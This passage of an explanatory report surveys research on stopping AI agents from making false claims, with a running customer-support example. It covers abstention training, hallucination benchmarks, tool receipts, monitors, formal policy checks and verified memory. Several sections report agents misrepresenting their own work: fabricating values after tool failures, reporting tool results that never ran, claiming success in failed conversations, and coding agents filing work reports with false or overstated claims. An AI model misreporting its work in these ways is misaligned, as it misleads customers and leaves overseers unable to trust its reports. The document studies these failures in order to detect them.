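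Training on these examples could also teach the model that Jane Austen wrote *Middlemarch*. To prevent this, VeriFY leaves false answers out of the loss, the quantity that training tries to reduce:

*L* = − Σ over stages *j* with *H*ⱼ = 0 of Σ over words *t* in stage *j* of ln *p*(*t* | everything before *t*)

*H*ⱼ is 1 if stage *j* contains a false answer and 0 otherwise. The false answer stays in the model's input, so the model learns to respond to it without learning to produce it. A stricter version leaves out everything up to and including the last false answer.

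Altinisik and colleagues compared VeriFY with two other ways of making a model abstain. Knowledge probing trains the model to refuse questions that it previously got wrong. Self-consistency samples several answers and abstains when they disagree. These are the results for Gemma-2-9B on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions:

| Method | Correct | Wrong | Declined, but the original model was correct | Other abstentions |
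|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 77.0% | 22.0% | – | 0.9% |
| Knowledge probing | 64.3% | 6.9% | 13.4% | 15.4% |
| Self-consistency | 74.0% | 11.3% | 4.4% | 10.2% |
| VeriFY, stricter version | 74.7% | 10.0% | 4.5% | 10.8% |

VeriFY more than halved the wrong answers and lost few correct ones. Self-consistency did almost as well on this model, though it needs repeated sampling. VeriFY had a much larger advantage on some smaller models. With Qwen2.5-3B, self-consistency cut correct answers from 55.5% to 14.8%, while the stricter VeriFY kept 52.2%. Small models are apparently bad at judging whether their own answers agree.

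Altinisik and colleagues report that hallucinations fell by 9.7% to 53.3% overall, while recall fell by 0.4% to 5.7%. Recall is the share of answerable questions that the trained model answers, where a question counts as answerable if the trained model gets it right, or if it declines a question that the original model got right. Both effects are larger in their detailed TriviaQA results. Across eight models, the two versions that mask false answers removed 32% to 76% of the wrong answers, but recall was 85% to 94%, so the models declined 6% to 15% of the questions they could have answered.

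The signal also seems to be specific to each family of models. When Qwen2.5-7B was trained on examples generated by Gemma-2-9B, it almost never abstained. The training helps less with recent facts. On the November 2025 edition of FreshQA, a benchmark that includes questions about changing facts, 50% of the original Gemma-2-9B's answers were right. VeriFY raised this to 58%, so when the trained model didn't abstain, about two in five of its answers were still wrong.

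### How often leading models guess

Commercial models differ enormously in how they behave when they don't know something. AA-Omniscience, a test by the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, asks factual questions in fields such as law, health and software engineering. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines the hallucination rate as

incorrect / (incorrect + partial + not attempted)

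The denominator leaves out every question the model answered correctly. A rate of 59% therefore means that the model gave a wrong answer to 59% of the questions it didn't get right, and a partial answer or none to the rest. It doesn't mean that 59% of its answers were false.

Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reported that rate for GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026, and 55% for the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol. Three weeks earlier, Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) reported 50% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon.

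A low hallucination rate doesn't require much knowledge. LFM3-1.7B, a tiny model, has a rate of 8%, and a model that refused every question would have a rate of 0%. Gemini 4 Argon answered about 48% of the questions correctly, so its 4% rate means it answered about 2% of all questions wrong. Claude Fable 5.2 had the highest accuracy, at 79%. Its net score, the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, is 67, which implies wrong answers on about 12% of all questions and a hallucination rate of more than half.

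Whether Fable or Argon is better for an agent depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. Fable is clearly better if a wrong answer does as much harm as a right one does good, which is the weighting used in the net score. If declining to answer does no harm, Argon becomes better once a wrong answer does a little over three times as much harm as a right one does good. A false recall notice could easily do that much harm.

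Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in September that the hallucination rate had fallen from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra, with no loss of accuracy. These figures support the idea that developers can train models to decline to answer instead of guessing. They don't show how well each model distinguishes its good guesses from its bad ones, because a model can also lower its hallucination rate by declining more often regardless of how good its guesses are.

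### When the model is confidently wrong

All of these methods rely on signs of uncertainty, so they can miss errors that a model makes consistently. If a mistake was common in its training text, the model may repeat it in every sample. For example, many shops allow returns for 30 days, so the support agent's model might write "30 days" in all five samples. The semantic entropy would be zero, even though the return period for appliances is 14 days. Training also cannot supply private or recent facts, such as the day a particular parcel arrived. The best a model can do from memory is decline to answer, which avoids a false statement but leaves the customer without the information.

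Supporters reply that a model's activations can reveal more than its answers do. Altinisik and colleagues cite work by Orgad and colleagues (2024) showing that a model may represent the correct answer internally while consistently writing a wrong one, which a probe could detect but repeated sampling could not. Supporters also suggest comparing several models, since they may not share the same mistake. Goel and colleagues built a system, FINCH-ZK, that has different models answer rephrased versions of a question and then checks each sentence of the original answer against all of their answers. On FELM, 84% of the answers it flagged as containing errors did contain them, compared with 77% when Claude 4 Sonnet produced all the samples. But it still missed nearly half of the faulty answers, and the other models have no more access to the shop's delivery records than the first one did.

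In UniFact (December 2025), Su and colleagues compared internal signals with outside evidence as ways to detect wrong answers. Two models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-14B, answered six sets of general-knowledge questions. A judge model marked each answer right or wrong by comparing it with the reference answer and its supporting passages, and human reviewers agreed with at least 97% of its labels. Thirteen methods used internal signals, such as word probabilities, activations and agreement between samples, to identify the wrong answers. Four others searched Wikipedia and judged the same answers using what they found, without access to the reference answers.

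The scores are AUCs, which measure the probability that a method rates a randomly chosen wrong answer as more suspicious than a randomly chosen right one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. The table shows the average scores over the six question sets.

| Method | What it uses | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-14B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length-normalised entropy | Word probabilities | 0.72 | 0.66 |
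| SelfCheckGPT, contradiction version | Repeated answers | 0.64 | 0.61 |
| Semantic entropy | Repeated answers | 0.46 | 0.52 |
| MIND | Activations (a probe) | 0.69 | 0.60 |
| BERT-QA | Search and a small classifier | 0.72 | 0.66 |
| LLM-QA | Search and a language-model judge | 0.62 | 0.68 |
| Pipeline | Search first, entropy if search fails | 0.79 | 0.73 |

Word probabilities alone did about as well as the evidence-based checks, which is a good result for a method that needs no search. Still, no single method is good enough to decide alone what an agent may tell a customer. Semantic entropy did no better than guessing, but its developers reported much better results in *Nature* in 2024, so the low score may be due more to this set-up than to the method.

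The ranking also changed between question sets. On PopQA, which includes many obscure subjects, Llama's length-normalised entropy scored 0.59, compared with 0.83 for the best evidence-based method. MIND, a probe, scored 0.80 with Llama but 0.56 with Qwen, so developers would have to retest a probe whenever they change models.

Su and colleagues then looked at whether the methods made the same mistakes. When one internal method misjudged an answer, another internal method was right about 50% of the time, which is no better than chance. The result was the same for two evidence-based methods. When they paired an internal method with an evidence-based one, the figure rose to 63%, so the two kinds of check seem to fail for different reasons.

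An evidence-based check can miss an error when the search doesn't find the right passage. In one example, a model wrongly credited Michel Legrand and Al Burton with the theme from the television series *S.W.A.T.* The search found nothing about the composer, but the check accepted the answer anyway. It rejected the answer when given the right passage. Internal checks fail when a correct answer can be worded in many ways. In another example, a model correctly answered that Foo Fighters formed before Awolnation, then added a sentence about the band's history. The check counted uncertainty about the phrasing as uncertainty about the fact and raised a false alarm.

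Combining the two approaches usually helped. The simplest hybrid averages an internal score and an evidence-based score. The pipeline in the table accepts the evidence-based verdict if the search settles the question and otherwise uses entropy. A hybrid had the best score in 10 of the 12 combinations of model and question set, but that somewhat overstates their advantage, because Su and colleagues tried five hybrids and the best one varied. The pipeline scored only 0.50 on one set with Qwen, where MIND alone reached 0.72.

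UniFact is a fairly easy test of internal signals because all its questions concern public facts that the models could have learned in training. It therefore provides little evidence of how well these signals work for private claims such as "Your order arrived on 3 May".

### Using confidence to decide when to search

A less ambitious use of uncertainty is to choose which claims to check with a search. FIRE did this by asking the model how confident it was, and EAVer follows the same idea by skipping the search for groups of high-confidence claims. But models tend to overstate their confidence when asked. *Fact-Checking with Large Language Models via Probabilistic Certainty and Consistency* (Wang, Khalid and colleagues, 2026) replaces the model's own estimate with two measurements.

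The first, certainty, is usually the gap between the probabilities the model assigns to "true" and "false" when it judges the claim, |*p*(true) − *p*(false)|. If the model's two most probable words express the same verdict, the program sets certainty to 1.

The second measurement is consistency. The model explains the claim several times assuming it is true and several times assuming it is false. Another model estimates how strongly the two sets of explanations contradict each other, and consistency is 1 minus the average estimate. If the claim is that Sydney is the capital of Australia, a model that knows the answer will write that the capital is Canberra under either assumption, so its explanations agree. A model that doesn't know is more likely to argue for whichever assumption it is given.

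The two measurements determine what happens next:

| | Explanations agree | Explanations conflict |
|---|---|---|
| High certainty | Give a verdict without searching | Search on the points where the explanations conflict |
| Low certainty | Have the model identify what information is missing, then search for it | Search repeatedly, reviewing the evidence each time |

The combined measure tracked accuracy better than self-reported confidence did. On SciFact, a set of scientific claims, the average gap between Gemini 2.5 Pro's confidence and its accuracy fell from 23.5 to 12.9 percentage points. Verdicts also improved. On HoVer, whose claims require evidence from several documents, GPT-4o's F1 on false claims rose from 0.66 with FIRE to 0.76. The gain depends on the model. F1 on false claims from FELM rose from 0.23 to 0.66 for GPT-3.5-turbo, but only from 0.65 to 0.68 for the stronger GPT-4.1.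 Current models may gain even less accuracy, which would make fewer searches the main benefit. Wang and colleagues' main comparisons measure accuracy, not the number of searches saved.

The weak point is the top-left cell of the table, where confident errors go unchecked. "Our refund window is 30 days" could easily be one of them. The agent can use the model's confidence to decide whether to look up how a dishwasher's filter works, but it should look up refund terms, delivery dates and recalls however confident the model is.

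## The case for checking claims against logs, records and rules

A shop's order database and the log of its agent's tool calls can settle whether the agent's claim about a delivery date or a refund is true, without a web search or an estimate of the model's confidence. On this view, ordinary software should check such claims. A program that compares two dates or searches a log gives the same result every time, costs almost nothing to run and isn't affected by confident wording.

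The case for checking claims against records is strongest when the claims are about the agent's own actions, because the runtime (the software that runs the agent's tools) can keep a complete list of what the agent did. Nobody has such a list for events in the outside world. The same approach works wherever an authoritative register exists. For example, a program can look up a court citation in a legal database.

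### When a tool fails or never runs

Agents often misreport when a tool returns nothing useful. In *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026) wrote 1,024 questions about invented internal systems, asking, for example, for the balance of a particular account, and forced the model to call a tool for each answer. The tool always failed, in one of eight ways. Two, a server error and a timeout, came with the status "error". The other six came with "ok", but the value was garbled, empty, redacted, out of date or cut off, or its field was missing.

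The main model was Gemini 2.5 Flash, and Gemini 2.5 Pro judged its replies. Sethi and colleagues call a reply dishonest if it states, without a warning, a value that the tool's result can't support, or declines to answer but gives a false reason, such as a lack of permission. On the 688 questions within the tool's stated purpose, 14.10% of replies were dishonest, nearly all because the model stated an unsupported value.

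The rate of dishonest replies depended mostly on the status the tool reported. None of the replies was dishonest when the tool reported an error, but when the status was "ok", the rate ranged from 3.5% for cut-off results to 45.3% for redacted ones. These figures probably overstate how many customers would be misled, because they include replies that repeat garbled text, such as "The current balance is #Zx!!".

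Sethi and colleagues then required the model to write a status line, either OK or FAILED, before its answer. This cut the rate of dishonest replies from 14.10% to 0.87%. A simple program can also read the line and stop the reply. With the standard prompt of CrewAI, a framework for building agents, the rate fell proportionally less, from 28.3% to 6.1%. But every tool call in the benchmark fails, so a model that always wrote FAILED would get a perfect score. The experiment doesn't show how often the line makes a model withhold a value that the tool did return.

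Three other models, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, also fabricated more when prompted to base their answer on the tool's value. None of the four is a leading model today, so current rates of fabrication may be lower.

An agent can also report a result without running any tool. Gurram (2026) tested 13 mostly older models for this in *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do*. The share of runs with a made-up result was 0% for GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-7B, 38.5% for Gemini 2.0 Flash and 42.5% for Hermes-3-Llama-3.1-8B. The test software caused much of the problem. Models often wrote a tool request and a final answer together, and the software accepted the answer and ended the run before the tool could start. This explains 462 of the 469 runs in which a proprietary model used no tool. Developers can prevent this by rejecting any final answer that arrives with a pending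 tool request.

Gurram's study also shows that an agent's score can depend heavily on whether the records are checked. Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 63.4% under a common shortcut, which looks for words from a reference answer in the agent's reply. It scored 5.6% when a program checked which tools had run, with what inputs, and whether the values in the reply matched the tools' outputs. The program disagreed with the majority of three human annotators on 18 runs. The tool outputs supported the program in 16 of these and the annotators in none, because the annotators had seen only a description of each task.

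### Claiming success, and mixing up products

More recent models make false claims about their own work too. Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, studied 9,876 simulated customer-service conversations by eight models, including Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2. The agents failed in about 22% of the airline and retail conversations. They claimed success in their closing messages in 45% of the airline failures and 47% of the retail failures, or about one in ten of all conversations in the two settings. The share was only 3% of failures in telecom, the one setting where the simulated customer could check the result independently. With only one such setting, the difference may have other causes.

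Advani also had five language models read some of the conversations and judge whether the agent had succeeded. None reached an AUC above 0.65, where guessing gives 0.5, even when given the full task specification. The judges tended to accept a confident closing message as evidence of success. A simple classifier based on word frequencies reached 0.83, but a shop with access to its own database can look up whether a refund exists instead of inferring it from the wording.

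Even an agent that runs the right tools can attach a result to the wrong thing. Suppose the support agent compares several dishwashers, recommends the Norvik D40 and then quotes the warranty of the D45. Zhu, Guo and Dong (2026), in *Phantom Merge*, gave this kind of error its name. A phantom merge is a claim about the chosen item that the item's own records don't support, and that meets at least one of three conditions:

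- The value belongs to another item, as with the warranty.
- The agent presents the customer's requirement as a feature of the item. A customer who asks for a quiet dishwasher might hear that the D40 is quiet, though its record doesn't mention noise.
- The claim contradicts the item's record, and the value has neither of those origins.

Zhu and colleagues tested four open-weight models on four kinds of task. The share of runs with a phantom merge ranged from 0.4% for Gemma-4-31B in retail to 54.1% for Qwen3-32B in telecom. In a set of shopping runs chosen to contain many phantom merges, 30% to 56% of the runs where the agent completed the task correctly still had one. A simple search of the trace can miss these errors because the D45's warranty does appear in the tool results.

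To correct these errors, Zhu and colleagues keep the chosen product fixed, use the model's activations to pick out doubtful claims, and check them against that product's record. They then replace wrong values or delete the claims. On a shopping test, this cut the share of runs with a phantom merge from 51.4% to 6.2%, and the number of claims fell by about a fifth. The same detection method also scored the corrected answers, with some manual checks, so the real improvement may be smaller. For fields such as price and warranty, a shop could skip the detector and compare every value with the product's record.

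### Tool receipts

Basu (2026), in *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs*, describes a system called NabaOS that compares an agent's reply with signed records of its tool calls. It works in five steps:

1. The model requests a tool call, and the runtime runs it.
2. The runtime writes a receipt with an ID, the tool's name, the time, the number of results and key facts from the output, such as names and prices. The receipt also holds a hash of the input and another of the output. A hash is a short code computed from data, and any change to the data produces a different code.
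3. The runtime signs the receipt with a secret key that the model never receives.
4. The model reads the tool's output and the receipt's ID and writes its reply. It also labels each claim, for instance as tool output or as an inference, and gives the ID of the receipt that supports it.
5. A program finds each receipt, checks the signature and compares the claim with the recorded count and facts.

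The published formula for the signature is

signature = HMAC-SHA256(ID | tool name | input hash | output hash | time, secret key)

HMAC-SHA256 is a standard method for computing a code from a message and a key. Without the key, nobody can produce the right code for a new or altered message, so the model can't forge a receipt for a call that never happened.

Suppose an agent claims, "I have opened the refund". If there is no receipt from the refund tool, the missing receipt contradicts the claim, and if the model invents a receipt ID, the lookup fails. A genuine receipt isn't enough, because the tool may have refused the refund, or the agent may have opened one for another order. The recorded facts therefore need to include the refund's status, order number and amount, and the developer who connects the refund tool has to choose those fields in advance.

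Basu writes that changing the result count would invalidate a receipt's signature, but the signature formula leaves out the count, the extracted facts and the duration. Someone who can edit stored receipts could change a count from 0 to 1 and the signature would still match. The model can't edit them, so this gap doesn't help it fake a refund, but the gap does make the receipts weaker evidence in a later dispute. A developer can fix this by signing every field, or by saving the full output and recomputing the count and facts from it, since the signature covers the output's hash.

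Basu tested the system on 1,800 scripted scenarios in four languages. Basu had inserted an error in two thirds of them, with 200 scenarios for each type of error.

| Inserted error | Example from the shop | Detected |
|---|---|---|
| Tool call that never happened | "I have opened the refund", with no refund call | 94.2% |
| False absence | "You have no open orders", when the search found two | 91.3% |
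| Wrong fact | A delivery date that differs from the database's output | 89.1% |
| Wrong count | "You have five orders", when the tool returned three | 87.6% |
| Inference presented as fact | "You were unhappy with it", when the customer only asked for a return | 82.3% |
| Source never opened | A link to a recall notice that the agent didn't fetch | 78.4% |

The system also flagged 4% of the replies that had no errors and added about 12 milliseconds per reply. Basu gives an overall detection rate of 91%, but the rates for the six equally common types average 87%. It is also odd that the system missed 6% of the invented tool calls, since a missing receipt is easy to detect. It is probably harder to work out which receipt a sentence refers to.

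These rates may not hold in real use. The errors were made by systematically editing correct replies, such as changing "3 emails" to "5 emails", and a model's own errors may be subtler. Part of the method relies on the model to label its own claims. About 92% of Claude's replies and 85% of those from open-weight models included the labels, and the system treats a reply without them as unsupported. Some guesses can pass if the model labels them as tool output, although the checks for missing calls and wrong counts work without labels.

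A shop can avoid most of this difficulty with refunds by having the runtime write the confirmation. If the refund tool returns a success status and a reference number, the runtime inserts a fixed sentence containing both. If the runtime also blocks any refund confirmation the model writes, the customer sees a confirmation only when the tool has returned that status and number.

### Checking whether a tool's result makes sense

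A receipt shows only that a tool returned a certain output, so a receipt for a garbled balance is still valid. *Outcome Monitors* (Panthi and Abdelfattah, 2026) describes a program that checks the output itself. The program learns rules from normal runs or takes them from public descriptions of the data. For example, a price must be above zero, an order's status must be one of a few known words, and the payment must equal the total of the items. When a result breaks a rule, the program leaves the result unchanged but adds a notice, which the agent can ignore, that names the broken rule and lists other tools to try.

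On ToolMaze, a benchmark of tasks with faulty tools, four models together completed 35 of 320 runs (10.9%) without the monitor and 90 (28.1%) with it. In a simulated shop, DeepSeek V4 Flash completed 41 of 100 runs without the monitor and 55 with it. All of that gain came from orders with an impossible status. When the payment didn't match the items, the agent completed 35 of 50 runs with or without the monitor.

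The list of alternative tools seems to matter more than the warning. When Panthi and Abdelfattah removed the list from the notice, completion fell back to what it was without a monitor. Sethi and colleagues found that models honestly report a failure when the tool labels it as one, but a customer who wants a delivery date also needs the agent to know where else to look.

The monitor can catch only the kinds of faults that its rules describe. It flagged about 80% of the faulty results in a test on ToolMaze, but only about 46% of faults modelled on real incidents. In one breakdown of the latter, it caught 25 of 30 faults in structured values and 6 of 27 in ordinary-looking text. For example, a rule about the order of dates could catch a record of a parcel arriving before the shop sent it, but not one that gives the arrival date as 3 May instead of 5 May when both dates are after the parcel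 was sent.

The monitor also flagged 1.39% of normal results in the ToolMaze test. If one result in a thousand were faulty, the monitor would raise about 17 false alarms for every fault it caught at the 80% detection rate.

### The refund window as a formula

A policy document contains rules instead of records, so a program has to check whether a reply follows from the rules, rather than whether it matches a field in a database. To do this, the program needs the rules in formal logic. Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing business, sells a service called Automated Reasoning checks that works this way. Language models translate the policy into logic, and people can review and correct the translation. When an agent answers a question, language models translate the question and answer too, and a program called a solver works out whether the answer follows from the rules.

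Suppose the shop accepts returns for 30 days after delivery, or 14 days for appliances. Let *d* be the number of days since delivery, *A* mean "the product is an appliance" and *R* mean "the customer qualifies for a refund". The policy becomes four rules:

- (not *A* and *d* ≤ 30) ⇒ *R*
- (not *A* and *d* > 30) ⇒ not *R*
- (*A* and *d* ≤ 14) ⇒ *R*
- (*A* and *d* > 14) ⇒ not *R*

The second and fourth rules are necessary because "if *d* ≤ 30, then *R*" does not determine whether *R* holds on day 31. In the notation from AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks concepts*, the last rule would be `(=> (and isAppliance (> daysSinceDelivery 14)) (not refundEligible))`.

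Call the whole set of rules *M*, the facts of the case *P* and the agent's conclusion *C*. If the agent replies "You can get a refund", *C* is *R*, and the three main verdicts are:

| Verdict | Condition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Valid | *M* and *P* imply *C* | A dishwasher delivered 10 days ago |
| Invalid | *M* and *P* imply not *C* | A dishwasher delivered 20 days ago |
| Satisfiable | *M* and *P* imply neither | A delivery 20 days ago, with no product named |

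The agent's original sentence, "Our refund window is 30 days", gets the verdict "satisfiable". For this customer, it means that an appliance qualifies at any time in the first 30 days, which is true on day 10 but false on day 20. The solver returns one case where the claim is true and one where it is false, which shows the agent what to correct.

AWS launched the service widely in August 2025, promising in *Automated Reasoning checks is now available in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* (2025) "mathematically rigorous guarantees" that replies follow a company's rules. The guarantee applies only to the solver's step. According to the service's documentation, the translation into formal logic may contain errors because language models do it.

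In the developers' own evaluation, An, Bayless and colleagues, in *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification*, report a "soundness" of 99.4%. This is the share of all decisions that weren't wrongful approvals, so a verifier that never approved anything would score 100%. They used 563 questions and answers about public documents, ran each three times, and had no human correct the translated rules. Their counts give these error rates:

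| Method | False support rate | False rejection rate |
|---|---|---|
| Automated Reasoning checks, three translations must agree | 1.8% | 85.1% |
| Automated Reasoning checks, one translation | 4.8% | 72.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 as judge | 6.3% | 64.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 as judge, with extended thinking | 8.8% | 45.0% |

The strictest version approved very few bad answers, but it also approved only about one in seven good ones. With a single translation, the method was only somewhat stricter than a language model that judged the answer directly. Requiring three translations to agree therefore seems to provide much of the protection against wrongful approvals, but it also causes many of the rejections.

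An and colleagues reply that the agent can use the solver's explanation to rewrite a rejected answer. On policies from six businesses, three rounds of rewriting raised the share of approved answers from 9% to 46%, as judged by the same system. Each check takes 5 to 15 seconds on average, so several rounds would be slow for a customer waiting in a chat.

Human review of the rules also helps. In a test on an airline's refund policy, people spent several hours correcting the rules, which cut wrongful approvals from 2 of 18 to none and raised the share of good answers approved from 25% to 45.5%. About two thirds of the test questions had been available during the corrections, so the gain might be smaller on new questions.

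### Where exactness ends

A translation can lose a policy's exceptions. The airline policy first rules out refunds for passengers who didn't travel on a flight that operated, then lists exceptions. The automatic translation treated the first rule as absolute, so when the airline had denied a passenger boarding, the system judged the case impossible. The same could happen to the shop's appliance exception. If the translation keeps only "30 days", the solver will apply the wrong rule correctly and approve a refund for a dishwasher on day 20.

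Some policies are unclear even to people. "Within 30 days" could count from the order, the dispatch or the delivery, and a formal version of the rule has to use one of them. *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* (2026) combines exact checks for syntax errors and contradictions with a language model that judges whether the rules match the original wording. *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair*, by Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett, translates a rule into logic, back into ordinary language and into logic again, then uses a program to test whether the two formal versions are equivalent. A mismatch exposes an error, but the test will miss the error if both versions count from the order date and the policy meant the delivery date.

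The logic also covers only the facts its variables represent. AWS's documentation gives the example of a student who claims an extension with a fake doctor's note. The system might approve the claim if no variable records whether the note is genuine.

Checking a proposed tool call avoids part of the translation problem because the call already has named fields, such as an order number and an amount. *LEANGUARD* (2026) checks calls before they run, using a procedure mathematically proven correct. This could stop an improper refund rather than just correct a sentence about it. The proof still depends on the formal policy and the input data being right.

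Records can be wrong too. If a courier marks a parcel as delivered on 3 May but leaves it at the door on 5 May, the database, the receipt and the agent's reply will all show the wrong date. Benchmark answer keys can also be wrong. In the task files that Gurram audited, the sequence of tool calls stored as correct contradicted the question in 360 of 945 tasks, so Gurram's program had to work out the correct calls from the questions.

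A log can also show that an action happened without showing that it worked. In *RUIBench* (2026), a benchmark in which agents control robots, the coding agent Claude Code claimed success in 82.1% of its failed runs and Codex in 70.9%. Telling agents which individual actions had failed reduced the share of failed runs in which they claimed success only from 87.5% to 81.2%, because a task can fail even when every action succeeds.

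Software developers also receive false reports from agents. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, compared 435 reports from real coding sessions with the agents' logs and found at least one false or unsupported claim in 37.24% of the reports. They also examined 339 claims that agents had retracted after users challenged them, and 69.3% of these overstated the success of the work. In one case, the log confirmed that the agent had edited the code that sets up a database, but only running the program again showed that the edit hadn't fixed the missing tables.

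It is therefore safer for the support agent to say "I have opened the refund" than "You will have your money by Friday", which depends on what the bank does next. When the agent says the customer prefers store credit, software can confirm that it quoted its memory note correctly, but the note is only as reliable as the process that created it.

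## The case for checking facts before they enter memory

Suppose a customer returns a kettle and writes, "It was a gift, so store credit is fine." The support agent saves a note that the customer prefers store credit. A year later, the customer returns a dishwasher. The agent searches its memory, finds the note and issues store credit that the customer doesn't want. A better search wouldn't have helped, because the note was already wrong when the agent saved it.

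A memory system that decides what to keep by relevance, novelty and recency can't tell a false note from an otherwise identical true one. *ConsistencyGate* (Zhang and Li, 2026) gives the example of a note saying that Alice graduated in 2015 when the conversation said 2012. Comparing the note with the conversation would reveal the error. This is easiest when the agent writes the note, because it still has the conversation, whereas a later session may have only the note. A single check at that point also covers every later use of the note, including use by other agents.

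### How memory systems store and update facts

Memory systems such as Mem0, Zep and MemOS generally work in four steps. After a conversation, a language model extracts short records from it. The system then compares these with the ones it already has, and adds, merges or replaces records. When the user returns, the system searches for relevant records, and a model uses them to write its answer.

*HaluMem* (Chen, Niu and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark that scores extraction, updating and answering separately. In one of its examples of an extraction error, a user's new fascination with parrots has made them reconsider an old dislike, but the system records that the user dislikes parrots. In an updating error, the user reports that their health has worsened to "Poor", but the memory still has it as "Good".

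Language models generated the benchmark's 20 fictional users, a plan for how each user's career, health and tastes would change, and the resulting conversations. The standard version has 30,073 rounds of dialogue and a list of 14,948 facts that a system should store. It also contains traps, where the assistant says something false about the user and the user doesn't respond. Human reviewers checked more than half of the conversations and rated 95.7% of the annotations correct. GPT-4o judged the memory systems' results, some of which are below.

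| System | Listed facts stored | Accuracy of stored records | Updates made correctly | Updates missed | Questions answered correctly | Questions answered wrongly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MemOS | 74.1% | 59.6% | 62.1% | 37.5% | 67.2% | 15.2% |
| Zep | – | – | 47.3% | 52.3% | 55.5% | 21.9% |
| Supermemory | 41.5% | 60.8% | 16.4% | 82.5% | 54.1% | 22.2% |
| Mem0 | 42.9% | 60.9% | 25.5% | 74.0% | 53.0% | 19.2% |
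| Memobase | 14.6% | 32.3% | 5.2% | 94.3% | 35.3% | 30.0% |

The low accuracy comes mostly from records that the systems didn't need to write. Records that matched a listed fact scored between 86% and 92%. The published figures for Mem0 imply that its other records scored about 14%, and the result for MemOS is nearly the same.

Chen and colleagues could inspect the stored records of every system except Zep, and the traps worked on all the systems they inspected. Mem0 stored 43% of the false statements in the traps, and MemOS stored 55%. This is a serious risk for the support agent, because if it tells a customer "I know you prefer store credit" and the customer doesn't correct it, the memory system may record the agent's mistake as a fact about the customer.

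Missed updates were far more common than wrong ones, which made up at most about 1% of updates. Chen and colleagues point out that a system can't update a record it never stored, which left few opportunities for wrong updates. Missing records were also a large problem at the answering stage, where systems left 18% to 35% of questions unanswered. A check that only blocks false records can't prevent these omissions.

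On a longer version of the HaluMem benchmark that adds irrelevant conversation, Mem0 stored only 3% of the listed facts. MemOS stored 82%, but the accuracy of its records fell to 44%. The comparison warrants some caution because several people who built HaluMem also developed MemOS.

### Testing each record against the conversation

Most of these systems extract their records in a single pass and don't return to the conversation. Yang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Static Summarization*, describe a method from January 2026, called proactive memory extraction or ProMem, that does go back. It processes a conversation as follows:

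1. A language model drafts a list of records from the whole conversation. A second model separately lists the events in it, and the system adds any event that has no close match in the draft.
2. The system matches each record to the most relevant turn of the dialogue.
3. A small model trained to judge whether one text implies another compares the record with that turn. If the turn implies the record, the system keeps it.
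4. If the turn contradicts the record or doesn't settle it, a language model splits the record into single facts, and the small model tests each fact against the same turn.
5. A language model reads each fact that failed and either revises it to match the turn or discards it.
6. The system joins the surviving facts back together.

Suppose the draft record is "The customer received a kettle as a gift and prefers store credit." The customer's message implies only part of this, so the system splits the record in two to avoid discarding the true part. The claim that the kettle was a gift passes, but the claim about a general preference for store credit fails, and the language model might revise it to "The customer accepted store credit for the kettle."

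After these steps, ProMem also looks for links between events, such as one causing another. It writes a question about each suspected link and tries to answer the question from the records alone. If the records don't answer it, ProMem checks the link against the conversation and stores the link if the conversation supports it.

On HaluMem, the full method led to correct answers for 63.4% of questions, compared with 50.6% for extraction in one pass. Yang and colleagues also removed parts of the method one at a time:

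| Version | Listed facts stored | Accuracy | Questions answered correctly | Questions answered wrongly | Questions left unanswered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 81.4% | 94.7% | 63.4% | 17.4% | 19.1% |
| Without the test for false records | 80.8% | 93.4% | 60.4% | 21.4% | 18.3% |
| Without the search for missed events | 69.5% | 94.5% | 58.5% | 18.0% | 23.6% |

The accuracy column appears to count only records that match a listed fact, so it can't be compared with the accuracy figures in the earlier table. The test for false records raised accuracy by only about one point, but it cut wrong answers by four. Finding missed events increased correct answers more, which fits HaluMem's finding that omissions are a large part of the problem.

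With GPT-4o-mini, the test found unsupported content in 108 of 1,284 cases. The whole method took about four model calls and 21 seconds per conversation. That would be slow in a live chat, but extraction can run in the background after the customer leaves.

ProMem's main weakness is that it compares each record with only one turn. If a customer explains in one message that the kettle was a gift and agrees to store credit in another, neither message alone implies a record that contains both facts. Splitting the record into separate facts helps when each fact is matched to its own turn, but ProMem tests every part against the turn it chose for the whole record.

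### ConsistencyGate, MemTxn, Eywa and MemIR

Such checks are still unusual. In their survey of agent traces, Wang and colleagues rated seven memory systems, including Mem0 and MemGPT. All seven at least partly supported recording how the system wrote and retrieved its memories, but none fully supported handling conflicts or verifying a record against evidence.

Several newer designs try to fill this gap. Zhang and Li have a language model rate each record before storing it. *MemTxn* (Cui, Tang and colleagues, 2026) uses a fixed rule about words instead of a model. *Eywa* (Joshi, 2026) keeps the original evidence separate from what a model concludes from it. So does MemIR, the system described in *Mitigating Provenance-Role Collapse in Long-Term Agents via Typed Memory Representation* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026).

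| System | What it stores | What it blocks |
|---|---|---|
| ConsistencyGate | Ordinary text records | Records with an average support rating below 0.7 |
| MemTxn | Every version of a record, with its source, its date and a link to the previous version | Values whose words don't appear in the cited passage in the same order |
| Eywa | The original messages, unaltered, and records derived from them | Derived records that lack support or that change a date, amount or name |
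| MemIR | Quoted passages, search cues (such as names and times) and claims, each as a separate type | The use of anything as a fact unless it is a claim linked to a passage |

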